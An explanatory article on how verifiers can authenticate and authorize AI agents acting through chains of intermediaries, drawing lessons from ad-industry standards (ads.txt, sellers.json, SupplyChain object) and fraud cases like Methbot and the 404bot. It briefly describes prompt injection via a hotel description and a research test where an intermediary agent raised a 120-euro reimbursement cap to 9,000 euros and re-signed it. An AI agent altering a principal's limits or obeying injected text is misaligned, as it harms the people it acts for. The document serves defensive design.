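# Authorizing and tracing AI agents that act through chains of intermediaries

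## The problem of checking an agent several hops away

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling other software. It may search websites, query a database, send messages or pay for things. Agents also hand work to other agents, including ones run by other companies. Two common protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to call tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which they use to message each other. A task can pass through several companies this way, and the last one, which acts on it, may know nothing about the person who requested it.

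A shop, bank or database at the end of a chain of intermediaries has to decide whether to accept a request from a program it has never dealt with. The person at the start of the chain needs a way to find out later what the programs did in their name. Most mechanisms that engineers have proposed for agents are new and have little record of use, but online advertising has a longer record. Website advertising space also reaches buyers through chains of companies that often do not know one another. The industry has spent about a decade trying to keep false identities and hidden resale out of those chains, and outside researchers have measured the results.

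The *principal* is the person or organization an agent acts for. A *hop* is a single handoff of a task or offer from one party to the next, and an *intermediary* is any party between the principal and the place where the action happens. The *verifier* is the party that decides whether to accept a request.

### A hotel booking through three intermediaries

Ana asks the assistant on her phone to book a hotel in Lisbon for three nights, for at most 600 euros. The assistant doesn't deal with hotels, so it passes the task to a travel agent program at another company. The travel agent hires a booking agent that has access to reservation systems, and the booking agent contacts the hotel. Ana is the principal and the hotel is the verifier. Her request reaches the hotel in four hops, through three intermediaries.

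*Agentic Hotel Bookings*, from the trade publication Hospitality Net, already describes such a booking, in which the traveler does even less than Ana. After a meeting in another city appears in a calendar, a personal agent settles the rate, cancellation terms and payment with the hotel's agent or an intermediary's agent, and the traveler gets a confirmation email.

The hotel receives a connection from the booking agent's server and a reservation message with a guest's name, dates, a room type and a means of payment. The message may also identify where the booking came from. OpenTravel, a message format for travel reservations, has a "Source" entry for details of the requestor. In the schema that Liquid Technologies publishes, the sender can repeat this entry up to ten times to cover the delivery systems as well, so the message can include a chain of names. But the sender writes these entries,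 and the hotel has to take them on trust unless something else confirms them.

The hotel does not see Ana's request, her limit of 600 euros, or the assistant that first received the task. If the booking agent asks for a suite at 900 euros, the message looks the same as one from a guest who wanted the suite. Hotels had a version of this problem before AI agents. When one online travel agency resells rooms through another, the hotel's software shows only the agency the hotel has a contract with, according to *What Is OTA Re-Selling?*, a blog post from the hotel software company Softinn. Hospitality Today's *The hotel discovery layer* argues that agents make the problem worse because hotels cannot easily verify which agents took part or what alternatives they considered.

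Checking an agent several hops away is hard partly because the encryption that protects a web connection can prove to each side who is at the other end of that connection only. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that the original caller is invisible to anything past the first point where the encryption ends. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) explain in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* that A2A has the same problem one level up, because each hop is a new request and the intermediary becomes the direct caller of the next agent.

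### Four questions for the hotel

The hotel's problem consists of four separate questions:

- Who is calling?
- Who authorized the call, and what does the authorization cover?
- Did anyone alter the agent or its instructions on the way?
- Is this booking what Ana asked for?

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorization* establishes what that party may do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for specific actions. A hotel that verified all three could still make a booking that Ana never wanted.

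Suppose the hotel has a contract with the booking agent's operator and can authenticate the agent with certainty. The agent uses the same identity for all of its thousands of customers, so the hotel knows which agent is calling but not whether Ana gave it this task. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call authentication necessary but insufficient for this reason, and add that a service can trust a platform without knowing the human behind the request. Similarly, a genuine permission from Ana doesn't prove that the program presenting it is the one she gave it to, because that program may have copied it.

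Even if the hotel also has good evidence that Ana authorized a hotel booking, the travel agent may have raised her limit from 600 to 900 euros before passing it on. Or the permission may be unchanged, but the agent's operator may have swapped its underlying model or rewritten its standing instructions while keeping the same credentials. Otsuka and colleagues find that current mechanisms authenticate the "container" of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but don't check its content, meaning the agent's model, its instructions and the intent behind its next step.

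An unaltered agent with unaltered instructions can still book the wrong room. It may misread a cancellation policy, or follow text that someone planted in a hotel description (a *prompt injection*). People state goals, but Surapani and colleagues point out that a goal is not a boundary a machine can check, and that each hop may compress or drop some of the context. If Ana uses a wheelchair and the assistant passes on only the city, the dates and the price, every later check can succeed even though she can't get to the room without climbing stairs.

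A verifier that checks bookings one at a time will accept two at 400 euros each because each is under Ana's limit, even if the total exceeds it. Common authorization standards fix a program's permissions at the time of issue, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that the standards have no way to make those permissions depend on what the program has already done.

Public bodies are still asking how to solve this problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments on how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle cases where an agent acts "on behalf of" someone. The proposed project concentrates on agents inside companies and sets aside external agents from untrusted sources, which are the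 kind the hotel has to deal with.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most proposed answers combine a few cryptographic tools. One is the *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the *hash*. The same data always give the same hash, changing one character gives an entirely different hash, and if the function is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct other data with the same hash. If the hotel has a trustworthy copy of the hash of Ana's instructions, it can hash the instructions it received and compare the two. Getting a trustworthy copy is difficult because an intermediary that can replace the instructions can also compute a new hash and replace the original one.

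One remedy is a secret key that the legitimate parties share. The sender mixes the key into the hash, usually with HMAC, and any receiver with the same key can repeat the calculation. This prevents forgery by outsiders but not by anyone who holds the key, which in a chain of agents often includes the intermediaries.

Donno and colleagues showed this with a prototype in which a made-up insurance claim passes from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Their checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks. In a separate test, they gave the hospital's agent the shared key. The agent raised the maximum reimbursement from 120 to 9,000 euros, recomputed the hash and the HMAC, and sent the result under its own valid signature. The insurer's agent accepted it because the HMAC proved only that some holder of the key had written the authorization, and the hospital's agent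 held the key.

A *digital signature* avoids this by using two keys. The signer keeps a *private key* secret and gives out a matching *public key*. From a message *m* and the private key *sk*, the signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* was made from that exact message with the matching private key. The public key lets people check signatures but not make them. If the patient's agent had signed the 120-euro limit itself, and the insurer's agent had checked that signature, the hospital's agent could not have changed the figure unnoticed. In the same way, a signature from Ana's phone on "at most 600 euros" would protect that limit through any number of intermediaries, provided they pass the signature on and the hotel checks it.

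Even with signatures, the hotel needs another way to learn that a particular public key belongs to Ana. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signed statement is true. A copied message still passes verification, so Donno and colleagues added an expiry time and a one-time number that the receiver refuses to accept twice. Their full set of protections took a median of only about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time, and enlarged the message from 513 to 3,870 bytes.

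### Acting for someone and acting as someone

A *token* is a small data record, usually signed, that a party presents to prove an identity or a permission. When someone clicks "allow" so that an app can read their calendar, the app typically receives a token under OAuth 2.0, the most common standard for such permissions. Many of these are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that agents carrying such tokens across networks and tools run a growing risk of leaking them. Other tokens work only with a private key, which the presenter must use to sign something new each time, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

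*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the standard text on the difference between two ways a program can use someone else's rights. Under *impersonation*, program A receives B's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from B in that context. Under *delegation*, A keeps its own identity and is identified to the receiver as acting for B. A delegation token can contain both identities.

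If Ana gives the assistant her password for the hotel's website, the hotel's records show Ana logging in. If a 900-euro booking then appears, the hotel cannot tell from those records whether she or the program made it. With delegation, the entry would name the booking agent as well as Ana. Impersonation is nonetheless widespread because it is easy. NIST says that sharing personal and company credentials with agents is common, and that consumer businesses may therefore struggle to tell an agent from a human. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat their own agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

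Payment companies have begun to build protocols for authorizing and authenticating agents. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses a user's authorization as a signed mandate, uses a hash to tie the mandate to the contents of the transaction, and returns a receipt. Visa's narrower Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants.

Naming every party in a token does not limit what any of them may do. Limiting that requires *attenuation*, in which each party passes on less authority than it holds. *Bounded Agents* stresses this distinction, and the one attack that got past the main checks of Donno and colleagues illustrates it. They added the right to approve reimbursements to the hospital agent's permissions, and the check on the delegation path accepted the change because it compared the names and their order but not the permissions. Otsuka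 and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service in a chain of several hops trace the authority back to a human.

### The advertising chain

The owner of a website or app that sells advertising space is a *publisher*. When a visitor opens a page, the browser asks the publisher's ad server for an advertisement. *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* (2020) describes what happens next. If the publisher has no advertisement already arranged for this visitor, the ad server forwards the request to a selling platform, which sells space for publishers. Space not sold through private channels goes to an *ad exchange*, a marketplace that runs an auction and sends a bid request to several buying platforms, which bid for advertisers. The exchange picks a winner, and the address of the winning advertisement goes back through the chain to the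 browser.

Resellers make the chain longer. A selling platform may pass an offer to a reseller, which passes it to other buying platforms. The same ad space can be offered along several routes at once, although it can be sold only once. All this happens while the page loads, and publishers whose auctions run in the browser typically allow 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to *A Network Routing Approach to Supply Path Optimization in Programmatic Advertising* (Bădică and Bădică, 2026). The paper also cites audits in which fees and untraceable losses took up to 59% of advertisers' spending before it reached the publisher.

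A buying platform is in much the same position as the hotel. It receives a message from an exchange naming a website, but may have no direct connection to that website. The owner of a worthless site can pass it off as a well-known newspaper (*domain spoofing*), or a reseller can offer space that the publisher never allowed it to sell. In response, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the industry's trade body, introduced public lists of sellers and a record of the chain inside each offer. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) describes the lists as intended to let buying platforms do basic checks on what they are offered.

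| | The hotel | The ad buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Which program sent this booking? | Which exchange, and which seller, sent this offer? |
| Authorization | Did Ana permit it, and up to what price? | Did the publisher permit this seller to offer its space? |
| Alteration | Did anyone change Ana's limit or tamper with an agent? | Did anyone change the website's name or other details? |
| Outcome | Is this the room Ana wanted? | Did the advertisement appear on that site, in front of a person? |

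The two chains differ in direction. In advertising, an offer of goods travels from the publisher to the buyer, and money flows back. The buyer wants to know where the goods came from. With agents, a grant of authority travels from the principal to the hotel, which wants to know whose wishes it is carrying out. In both cases, a verifier has to judge a claim about a distant origin that reached it through parties with their own interests. This similarity makes the advertising record worth studying, within limits.

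The direction also affects who has reason to check. An advertiser that buys fake space loses its own money, so it has reason to demand checks from the buying platform it pays. Ana is absent when the hotel decides whether to accept a booking. If it accepts one for 900 euros when she authorized only 600, the bill goes to her first, so the hotel has less reason to check.

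## Public lists of authorized sellers: ads.txt

Domain spoofing is possible because the sender of a bid request can write any website's name in it. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions, one in which the fraudster invents the ad space and one in which the space is real but on a low-value site that the fraudster owns or works with. To get these offers into the market, the fraudster sets up a false publisher, or creates or breaks into a selling platform, and may mix in genuine offers as cover. Until 2017, buying platforms had no way to look up which companies a publisher allowed to sell its space.

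### Methbot and HyphBot

The Methbot case is well documented because it ended in a criminal trial. From September 2014 to December 2016, Aleksandr Zhukov ran Media Methane, a company that other advertising networks paid to place ads, mostly video, on websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, Zhukov rented more than 2,000 data center servers and programmed them to load real ads on blank pages. The servers reported that the pages belonged to more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times. They also imitated human visitors by moving a mouse pointer, stopping videos midway and appearing to be signed in to Facebook. Zhukov leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered addresses in the names of large American internet providers to make the servers look like home computers.

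White Ops, the security company that exposed Methbot in 2016, estimated that the operation made $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day. Krebs on Security (2016) reports that the company multiplied the number of fake video ads Methbot could serve by an assumed price of $13 per thousand. Fortune (2016) put that number at 200 million to 300 million a day. Prosecutors said victims paid "more than $7 million" over the whole scheme, an amount Zhukov would have made in under three days at the estimated rate. The estimate covers what the servers could have earned and the court figure covers what victims paid, but the gap is still very large. Most figures for the cost of ad fraud come from companies that sell protection against it, and few are ever checked against evidence from a court case.

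In November 2017 the advertising technology company Adform announced that it had found a larger network, HyphBot. HyphBot sent up to 1.5 billion requests a day through at least 14 exchanges and selling platforms, using more than 34,000 domains, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Newly-uncovered bot network HyphBot generated up to $1.3m a day* (2017). Buyers thought they were getting space on the sites of CNN, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. The network used infected devices with more than half a million internet addresses, whereas Methbot ran on rented servers.

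Adform estimated that HyphBot was three to four times the size of Methbot, and two outside experts checked Adform's analysis. But estimates of HyphBot's revenue were lower than those for Methbot, ranging from at least $500,000 a day in MarTech's *Here's a case of huge inventory fraud that ads.txt could vanquish* to at most $1.3 million a day in Mobile Marketing Magazine. The number of requests is a poor measure of sales because a request is only an offer.

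Publishers could also look for fakes by comparing reports from their ad servers with data from buying platforms. Sixteen publishers, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, did this and concluded that advertisers were spending $3.5 million a day on fake video space in the publishers' names, according to Digiday's *Study*. In a separate test with the Guardian's US operation, sellers of fake Guardian space took 72% of the money spent on video ads, according to MightyHive, an advertising services company.

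### What the file contains and how buyers use it

IAB Tech Lab (2017), the technical arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, announced ads.txt in May 2017. A publisher that adopts it puts a plain text file at a fixed address on its own website, such as cnn.com/ads.txt, and lists there the accounts that may sell its ad space. Bashir and colleagues reproduce part of CNN's file from May 2019, including these lines:

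```
google.com, pub-7439281311086140, DIRECT, f08c47fec0942fa0
pubmatic.com, 156565, RESELLER, 5d62403b186f2ace
pubmatic.com, 156599, DIRECT, 5d62403b186f2ace
```

Each line has up to four fields:

- The domain name of the exchange or selling platform.
- The *seller ID*, which is the number of an account at that exchange.
- The relationship. DIRECT means that the publisher holds the account itself, and RESELLER that it has authorized another company to run the account.
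- An optional code that identifies the exchange to a certification body, the Trustworthy Accountability Group.

PubMatic appears twice in CNN's file because CNN has its own account there and also lets a reseller offer its space.

Suppose a buying platform receives an offer from PubMatic for space on cnn.com, with seller ID 156599. The platform searches its previously downloaded copy of CNN's file for a line with both pubmatic.com and 156599, finds one, and may bid. If the ID weren't in the file, the platform should reject the offer. Exchanges are supposed to make the same check before they offer the space to anyone. YouTube posted a file with no sellers in it, which signaled to exchanges and buyers that nobody had permission to sell its space.

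The buyer gets the list straight from the publisher's website, so intermediaries who can change the bid request can't change the list. A buyer who checked it would have turned down Methbot's offers, unless the publisher had listed the account they came through. The hotel in Lisbon can't make the same check for Ana, because she has no public address where it could look up which agents act for her.

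### What a match does not prove

A match shows that the publisher authorized an account, but not that a particular offer sent through that account is genuine. A seller with a listed account can still write "cnn.com" in a bid request for ad space on another site, because nothing in ads.txt ties the request to the site. The industry planned a separate standard, ads.cert, for signing requests.

The file also has no field for the page where an ad will appear. Adalytics' *Marketers & ad tech companies should regularly audit log files* found that bid requests from websites owned by the newspaper company Gannett sometimes named a different page from the one the visitor was on. Several large exchanges, including Rubicon Project and PubMatic, served ads anyway.

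Some failures depend on how carefully the buyer checks. *Ads.txt Under Attack* (2025), by DoubleVerify, a company that sells ad verification, gives an example with an invented newspaper. A fraudster copies the newspaper's pages to a lookalike domain and sends bots there. The fraudster then opens an account with a reseller that the newspaper has listed and that doesn't vet its customers well, and sells the fake ad space through it under the newspaper's name. A buyer that only checks whether the file lists the reseller will accept the offer. A buyer that also compares seller IDs can catch the fraud if the offer carries the fraudster's own ID, but not if the reseller uses the ID the newspaper listed. DoubleVerify has counted more than 100 schemes of this type since 2017.

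Advertisers often couldn't check afterwards either. The reports they got from buying platforms included only domain names, so real and fake purchases appeared under the same name. The ad fraud researcher Augustine Fou pointed out in Digiday's *'It is a sticking plaster'* that a domain name is easier to fake than a seller ID. With the seller IDs, an advertiser could have checked whether the right account was paid.

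### Adoption and compliance in 2018 and 2019

Bashir and colleagues followed the standard through most of its first two years. They downloaded the ads.txt files of the 100,000 most popular websites 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019, at first twice a month and then monthly, adding sites as they became popular. After each round, an automated browser visited the sites and recorded which company's code had loaded which other company's code. They used these records to reconstruct 135 million chains that ended in an auctioned ad.

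Among sites that showed auctioned ads, the share with an ads.txt file rose from 46.6% in April 2018 to 62.3%. (The series starts then because the earliest browser visits failed to record images properly.) Only 19.7% of all the sites had a file by the end, but many of the others sold no space at auction and so had no reason to post one. About 40% of the thousand most popular sites had a file, compared with about 10% of the thousand least popular.

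To measure compliance, the researchers checked whether the publisher had listed the seller in each sale between neighboring companies in a chain. The share of publishers for which every such sale was compliant rose from 46% in April 2018 to 77% a year later. The true figures were probably lower, because the researchers compared company domains, not seller IDs, so a sale through a listed exchange counted as compliant even if it used the wrong account. They also identified exchanges from the ads.txt files themselves, so they left out any seller that no publisher had listed.

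The most important finding for long chains is that buyers in non-compliant sales were on average about one hop farther from the first authorized seller than buyers in compliant sales. Bashir and colleagues attribute this to large exchanges usually running the early auctions and enforcing the lists, while less reputable companies come in as the chain gets longer.

This happened even though every company in the chain could download the same file for free. A company three hops from the publisher had no contract with it and had less to lose than a direct partner by ignoring the list. If agents' permissions also depend on each intermediary choosing to check them, the checks will probably be weakest far from the principal, where the principal has the least influence over who takes part.

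However, the study can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of the kind of company found at each distance. A careful exchange might check just as well at the fourth hop as at the first. A browser can also capture only the handoffs that pass through it, so the chains would omit some resale between companies' servers.

Large companies broke the rules too. In the 20 most widespread non-compliant pairings, most of the buyers were exchanges or selling platforms, and they included eight of the sellers that publishers listed most often. Many of these companies had publicly called for strict enforcement. Large exchanges also kept selling ad space that nobody could verify. Only 59% of the publishers whose ad space went through Google's exchange had an ads.txt file.

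The files contained many mistakes. Of the 2,381 different seller domains listed, 1,346 were invalid, including rubicnproject.com, a misspelling of rubiconproject.com. That proportion makes mistakes look more common than they were, because each new misspelling counts as another domain even if it appears in only one file. About 10% of publishers had at least one line in the wrong format.

A misspelled line in an ads.txt file authorizes nobody, so it immediately harms the publisher and the seller it meant to list. According to an article in AdExchanger, buying platforms avoid sites with invalid files, and the publisher's revenue falls. Other mistakes are harder to find. Some publishers listed doubleclick.net, where Google ran its auctions, instead of google.com, the name Google requires. Both domains exist, so a test for invalid domains doesn't catch the error.

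Bashir and colleagues did not measure whether fraud fell. They would have needed either an exchange's internal data or a website whose ads.txt file they controlled, where they could see who sold the ad space. They tried to become a publisher, but every exchange they contacted required a site with millions of visitors a month. Their compliance figures are consistent with a fall in spoofing, but also with spoofers moving to listed accounts. They cite one estimate, from the fraud detection company Pixalate, that ads.txt reduced ad fraud by 10%.

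### Google's buying rule

Posting the file was easy because a publisher needs no cryptographic keys or special software, and MightyHive's chief executive said it cost nothing. Google, which runs one of the largest exchanges and a major buying platform, Display & Video 360, then gave publishers a strong financial reason to post the file.

At first, if a publisher had an ads.txt file, Google's platform bought its ad space only from the sellers listed there. Publishers without a file lost no sales, and fraudsters could still use their names. In 2018 Google gave advertisers the option to buy only from sites that had a file. About a month later, advertisers using the option accounted for 15% of purchases on the platform, and Google announced that the option would become the default by the end of the year, according to AdExchanger's *Google Strengthens Ads.txt Enforcement*. Publishers without a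 file now stood to lose much of the demand through Google.

The default started later than planned. *Google Sets Ads.txt Only as Default on Display & Video 360* (Cross, 2019) gives the date as August 2019. Google had reported in 2018 that nearly 90% of its publisher partners already had an ads.txt file. MediaPost's *Google Develops New Safeguards To Prevent Unauthorized Ad Inventory* reports that more than 93% of the web ad space available on Display & Video 360 was authorized before the default took effect.

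Bashir and colleagues ran their last crawl in April 2019, four months before the default began, so the default itself can't have caused the growth they recorded. Its announcement may well have contributed, but publishers also had their own reasons to stop the fakes, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Google's *Authorized Digital Sellers*, a help page for advertisers, gives the current rules for websites. An advertiser can choose between three settings:

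| Publisher's file | Direct sellers only | Direct sellers and resellers (default) | Also sites without a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the seller as DIRECT | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Lists the seller as RESELLER | Does not buy | Buys | Buys |
| Does not list the seller | Does not buy | Does not buy | Does not buy |
| No file | Does not buy | Does not buy | Buys |

The platform also checks intermediaries that the offer names in a record called the SupplyChain object. Google makes an exception for television apps and still buys from those that have no file.

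### Longer lists and the 404bot

Under these rules, publishers lose money immediately if they leave out a line, but adding an unnecessary one seems to cost nothing, so the lists grew. Bashir and colleagues found that the median file went from 25 valid lines in April 2018 to 40 in April 2019. A third of publishers had at least 100 lines, and 1% had at least 1,000. The website arcamax.com had 3,617 lines for 168 sellers, and 3,183 of those lines were for resellers.

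Sellers encouraged this by asking publishers to add lines for resellers as well as for themselves. The AdExchanger article advises that one line per partner is usually enough and that publishers should ask why each reseller needs to be listed. Publishers also failed to remove old lines. Advertising Week's *The Misunderstood Role of Ads.txt in the Transparency Puzzle* points out that a former seller keeps its access as long as its line stays in the file.

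About 10% of the ads.txt files that Bashir and colleagues collected were used by more than one publisher, and one was on 233 sites. Many of the groups of publishers sharing a file had an innocent explanation, such as a common owner or a company that managed advertising for independent sites under its own seller IDs. But DoubleVerify warns that copying a file across a network of sites also copies any bad reseller listed in it.

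According to PPC Land, Adform warned in 2017 that well-known sites' ads.txt files already listed networks that carried HyphBot's traffic. By then, trade publications were presenting HyphBot as proof that publishers needed ads.txt.

The clearest example of fraud through overlong lists is the 404bot, which the verification company Integral Ad Science made public in February 2020. It had been active since 2018. *IAS Threat Lab Calls for Industry To Update Ads.txt Files* (2020) estimated that it had affected more than 1.5 billion video ads and cost advertisers over $15 million, or about $10 per thousand ads.

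According to AdExchanger, a seller got onto a publisher's list and sold some of the publisher's real ad space. It also sold space from elsewhere under the publisher's name through the same authorized route, so buyers who checked ads.txt found a match every time. The seller showed the ads bought for that space to bots. The web addresses in the offers looked like those of ordinary articles but did not exist on the publisher's site, so the scheme was named after the "404" error for a missing page.

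The scheme involved a few hundred domains. Evgeny Shmelkov, who led the investigation, said they all had "huge" ads.txt files, with "lots of parties freely trusted". The long lists may not have caused the fraud, since a fraudster might also prefer large publishers, which tend to have longer lists. But every additional line gives one more company the chance to misuse a publisher's name, and few publishers can investigate hundreds of resellers.

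Integral Ad Science still considered ads.txt a success overall and wrote of a "dramatic decline" in abuse, without giving figures. It advised publishers to keep auditing their files. It also advised buying platforms to look for web addresses that don't exist, a check on the offer itself that the list can't provide.

Fraudsters have also copied other publishers' lists. DoubleVerify found this in a network it calls Synthetic Echo, made up of more than 200 websites with AI-generated articles. The file on nbcsportz.com, which has nothing to do with NBC, included sections from CNN's file. The copied lines don't let the site collect money, because the seller IDs in them belong to CNN's accounts and resellers. They can only make the site look respectable to a platform that judges a site by the exchanges on its list. To sell its own ad space, such a site can add its own accounts to the file, and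 they will pass the check because the site did authorize them.

*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) concludes that ads.txt and the related standards can't prevent this kind of fraud by themselves, because nobody enforces them properly. Enforcement by buyers would not be enough either, since the 404bot's offers complied with the lists.

### European news sites in 2025

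*Adoption of Supply Chain Transparency Standards in Europe* (Wakefield, 2025), from the trade association IAB Europe, gives more recent figures for a sample of 2,054 European online news publishers. At least 72.64% of them had an ads.txt file, and 99.83% of the lines in those files were valid.

The adoption figure isn't directly comparable with the 62.3% that Bashir and colleagues found. IAB Europe looked only at news publishers, which it took from third-party lists and checked by hand for ads. It didn't check whether they sold space through automated auctions, so some may not have needed a file. Its software also failed to download some files that may have existed, so the figure is a minimum. The figure doesn't measure how common the files are on other kinds of sites or outside Europe.

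"Valid" here means that a line has the right format. The study's examples of remaining errors include "ubiconproject.com", another misspelling of the company name that publishers were getting wrong in 2018. A line with that domain, a seller ID and the word DIRECT would count as valid, even though it authorizes nobody.

The researchers also tried to look up each account in sellers.json, a public file in which an exchange lists the accounts it sells for. They found a matching record for about 79% of the valid lines. For the rest, a buyer could see that the publisher had authorized an account, but couldn't use sellers.json to find out whose it was.

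## Declaring every reseller: sellers.json and the SupplyChain object

An ads.txt file shows a buyer that the company making an offer has the publisher's permission, but not who else handled the offer. Mediavine's *Sellers.json and the Supply Chain Object* gives the example of a publisher whose ad space goes from Mediavine, an ad management company, to a reseller and then to PubMatic's exchange. A buyer could see that the publisher allowed the reseller to sell its space, but not that Mediavine was also collecting payment. The file also identifies accounts only by number, so it doesn't show who owns them.

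In 2019 IAB Tech Lab introduced two standards to fill these gaps. In sellers.json, exchanges publish lists of their accounts. The *SupplyChain object* lists, inside each offer, the companies that take payment for it. According to PPC Land's *SupplyChain object*, an earlier record of the payment chain, from 2016, was not widely adopted because only members of the Trustworthy Accountability Group could use it.

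### What each company declares

An exchange's sellers.json file must have an entry for every party it may pay for ad space. Resellers and ad managers that sell space on other companies' sites have to publish a file too. Equativ's *Sellers.json and Supply Chain Object compliancy*, a guide from an ad exchange, gives this sample entry:

```
{
  "seller_id": "1234",
  "name": "mypublisher",
  "domain": "mypublisher.com",
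  "seller_type": "PUBLISHER",
  "is_confidential": 0
}
```

The seller ID matches the one in the publisher's ads.txt file, and the name and domain belong to the company that receives the money. The seller type is PUBLISHER if that company owns the site, INTERMEDIARY if it sells space on other companies' sites, and BOTH if it does both. An exchange can mark an entry as confidential and leave out the name and domain. An INTERMEDIARY entry doesn't list the sites the company sells for, so a buyer has to find them by searching publishers' ads.txt files for the seller ID.

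The SupplyChain object has a version number, a flag named `complete`, and a list of *nodes* in order from the publisher to the buyer. Each node has three required fields:

- `asi`, the domain of an advertising system, such as an exchange or reseller.
- `sid`, the seller's account number in that system.
- `hp`, which shows whether the node is part of the flow of payment. In version 1.0 it is always 1.

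If `complete` is 1, the sender claims that the list goes back to the owner of the site. The first seller creates the list with one node and sets `complete` to 1. Each reseller then copies the list, leaves the flag as it was and adds its own node. A reseller that receives an offer without a list starts a new one and sets the flag to 0. A reseller that doesn't want to name itself must send no list.

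### Checking a chain of three nodes

Suppose an invented newspaper, news.example, hires an ad manager. The manager sells the space through a reseller, which offers it on an exchange. The buying platform receives an offer with this list:

```
"complete": 1,
"nodes": [
  {"asi": "manager.example",  "sid": "101", "hp": 1},
  {"asi": "reseller.example", "sid": "202", "hp": 1},
  {"asi": "exchange.example", "sid": "303", "hp": 1}
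]
```

Account 101 is the newspaper's account with the manager, 202 is the manager's account with the reseller, and 303 is the reseller's account with the exchange. To check the list, the buying platform needs four public files:

| File | Entries for this chain |
|---|---|
| exchange.example/sellers.json | 303: reseller.example, INTERMEDIARY |
| reseller.example/sellers.json | 202: manager.example, INTERMEDIARY |
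| manager.example/sellers.json | 101: news.example, PUBLISHER |
| news.example/ads.txt | manager.example, 101, DIRECT |
| | reseller.example, 202, RESELLER |
| | exchange.example, 303, RESELLER |
| | OWNERDOMAIN=news.example |

The platform works backwards from the exchange:

1. The offer came through account 303 at the exchange, which matches the last node. In the exchange's file, that account belongs to reseller.example, the company in the node before.
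2. In the reseller's file, account 202 belongs to manager.example, the company in the first node.
3. In the manager's file, account 101 belongs to news.example and has the type PUBLISHER. The OWNERDOMAIN line, where a publisher names the company that owns the site, gives the same domain. The chain therefore reaches the owner, as the flag claims.
4. The newspaper's ads.txt file lists all three accounts.

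Vickers (2023), in *SupplyChain Object Deep Dive*, written for the security company HUMAN, groups these comparisons into three tests. A chain is *authorized* if the publisher's ads.txt file lists every seller in it, and *transparent* if every seller has a sellers.json entry with a domain. It is *consistent* if the nodes link up from the publisher to the account making the offer. Three changes to the example show which test catches which fault:

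| Change | Authorized | Transparent | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reseller's node is missing | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The exchange lists account 303 as PUBLISHER | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The reseller marks account 202 as confidential | Pass | Fail | Fail |

If the reseller's node were missing, the last node's account would still belong to reseller.example, but the node before it would name manager.example. If the manager's node were missing instead, the chain would start with an intermediary's account, even though the flag means it should start with a publisher's. The sender could avoid that failure by setting the flag to 0, but the buyer would then know that part of the chain was missing.

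The wrong seller type fails because an account in the middle of a chain must be INTERMEDIARY or BOTH. BOTH is acceptable anywhere in the chain, so the tests don't catch an exchange that applies it too broadly. They also don't catch a wrong label in ads.txt. If the newspaper lists account 303 as DIRECT, the chain passes all three tests, because authorization requires only that the account is on the list. To notice the error, the buyer has to compare the label with the seller type in the exchange's file.

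The confidential entry is allowed, but without a domain the buyer can't confirm that account 202 belongs to the manager. Google's *Identifying sellers through Sellers.json* explains that some publishers hold accounts in their own names and want privacy, and advises buyers not to base decisions on whether an entry is confidential.

### Nobody signs the nodes

The companies that take part in the sale supply all the information in this check, and none of them signs its node. Shortly before the standard was final, Wang and Garon (2019) warned in *Securing IAB SupplyChain objects* that someone could change an unsigned node to suggest that a reputable company was involved, or to hide an intermediary. They proposed that each company digitally sign its own node.

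The node-by-node check catches clumsy changes, such as the missing node above, but not a dishonest company that has a legitimate place in the chain. Like the seller in the 404bot scheme, the reseller in the example could sell other space under the newspaper's name. It would only need to attach the first two nodes from an earlier, genuine offer. The exchange would add the third node as usual, and the chain would pass every test because the accounts are real, the links match and the newspaper did authorize all three sellers. Vickers also notes that a fully valid chain may still be inaccurate.

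The names a sender can list in a hotel reservation have the same weakness. Some tokens for agents contain nested records of who is acting for whom, but the hotel would still need to know who vouched for each record.

### Errors in the files

A chain can also fail because an honest company made an error in one of the files. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* measured how common such errors were in February 2022. The researchers started from 669 websites that earlier studies and fact-checkers had identified as sources of misinformation. Of these, 251 had an ads.txt file and were among the million most popular sites. They paired each of the 251 with the site closest to it in popularity that had an ads.txt file and did not publish misinformation, then compared the ads.txt files with the exchanges' sellers.json files.

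| Error in ads.txt | Misinformation sites | Comparison sites |
|---|---|---|
| Seller ID that the exchange doesn't list ("fabricated") | 83% | 65% |
| Account labeled DIRECT that the exchange lists as INTERMEDIARY | 64% | 51% |
| Account labeled RESELLER that the exchange lists as PUBLISHER | 65% | 47% |
| Several accounts with the same relationship at an exchange that confirms only one | 49% | 33% |

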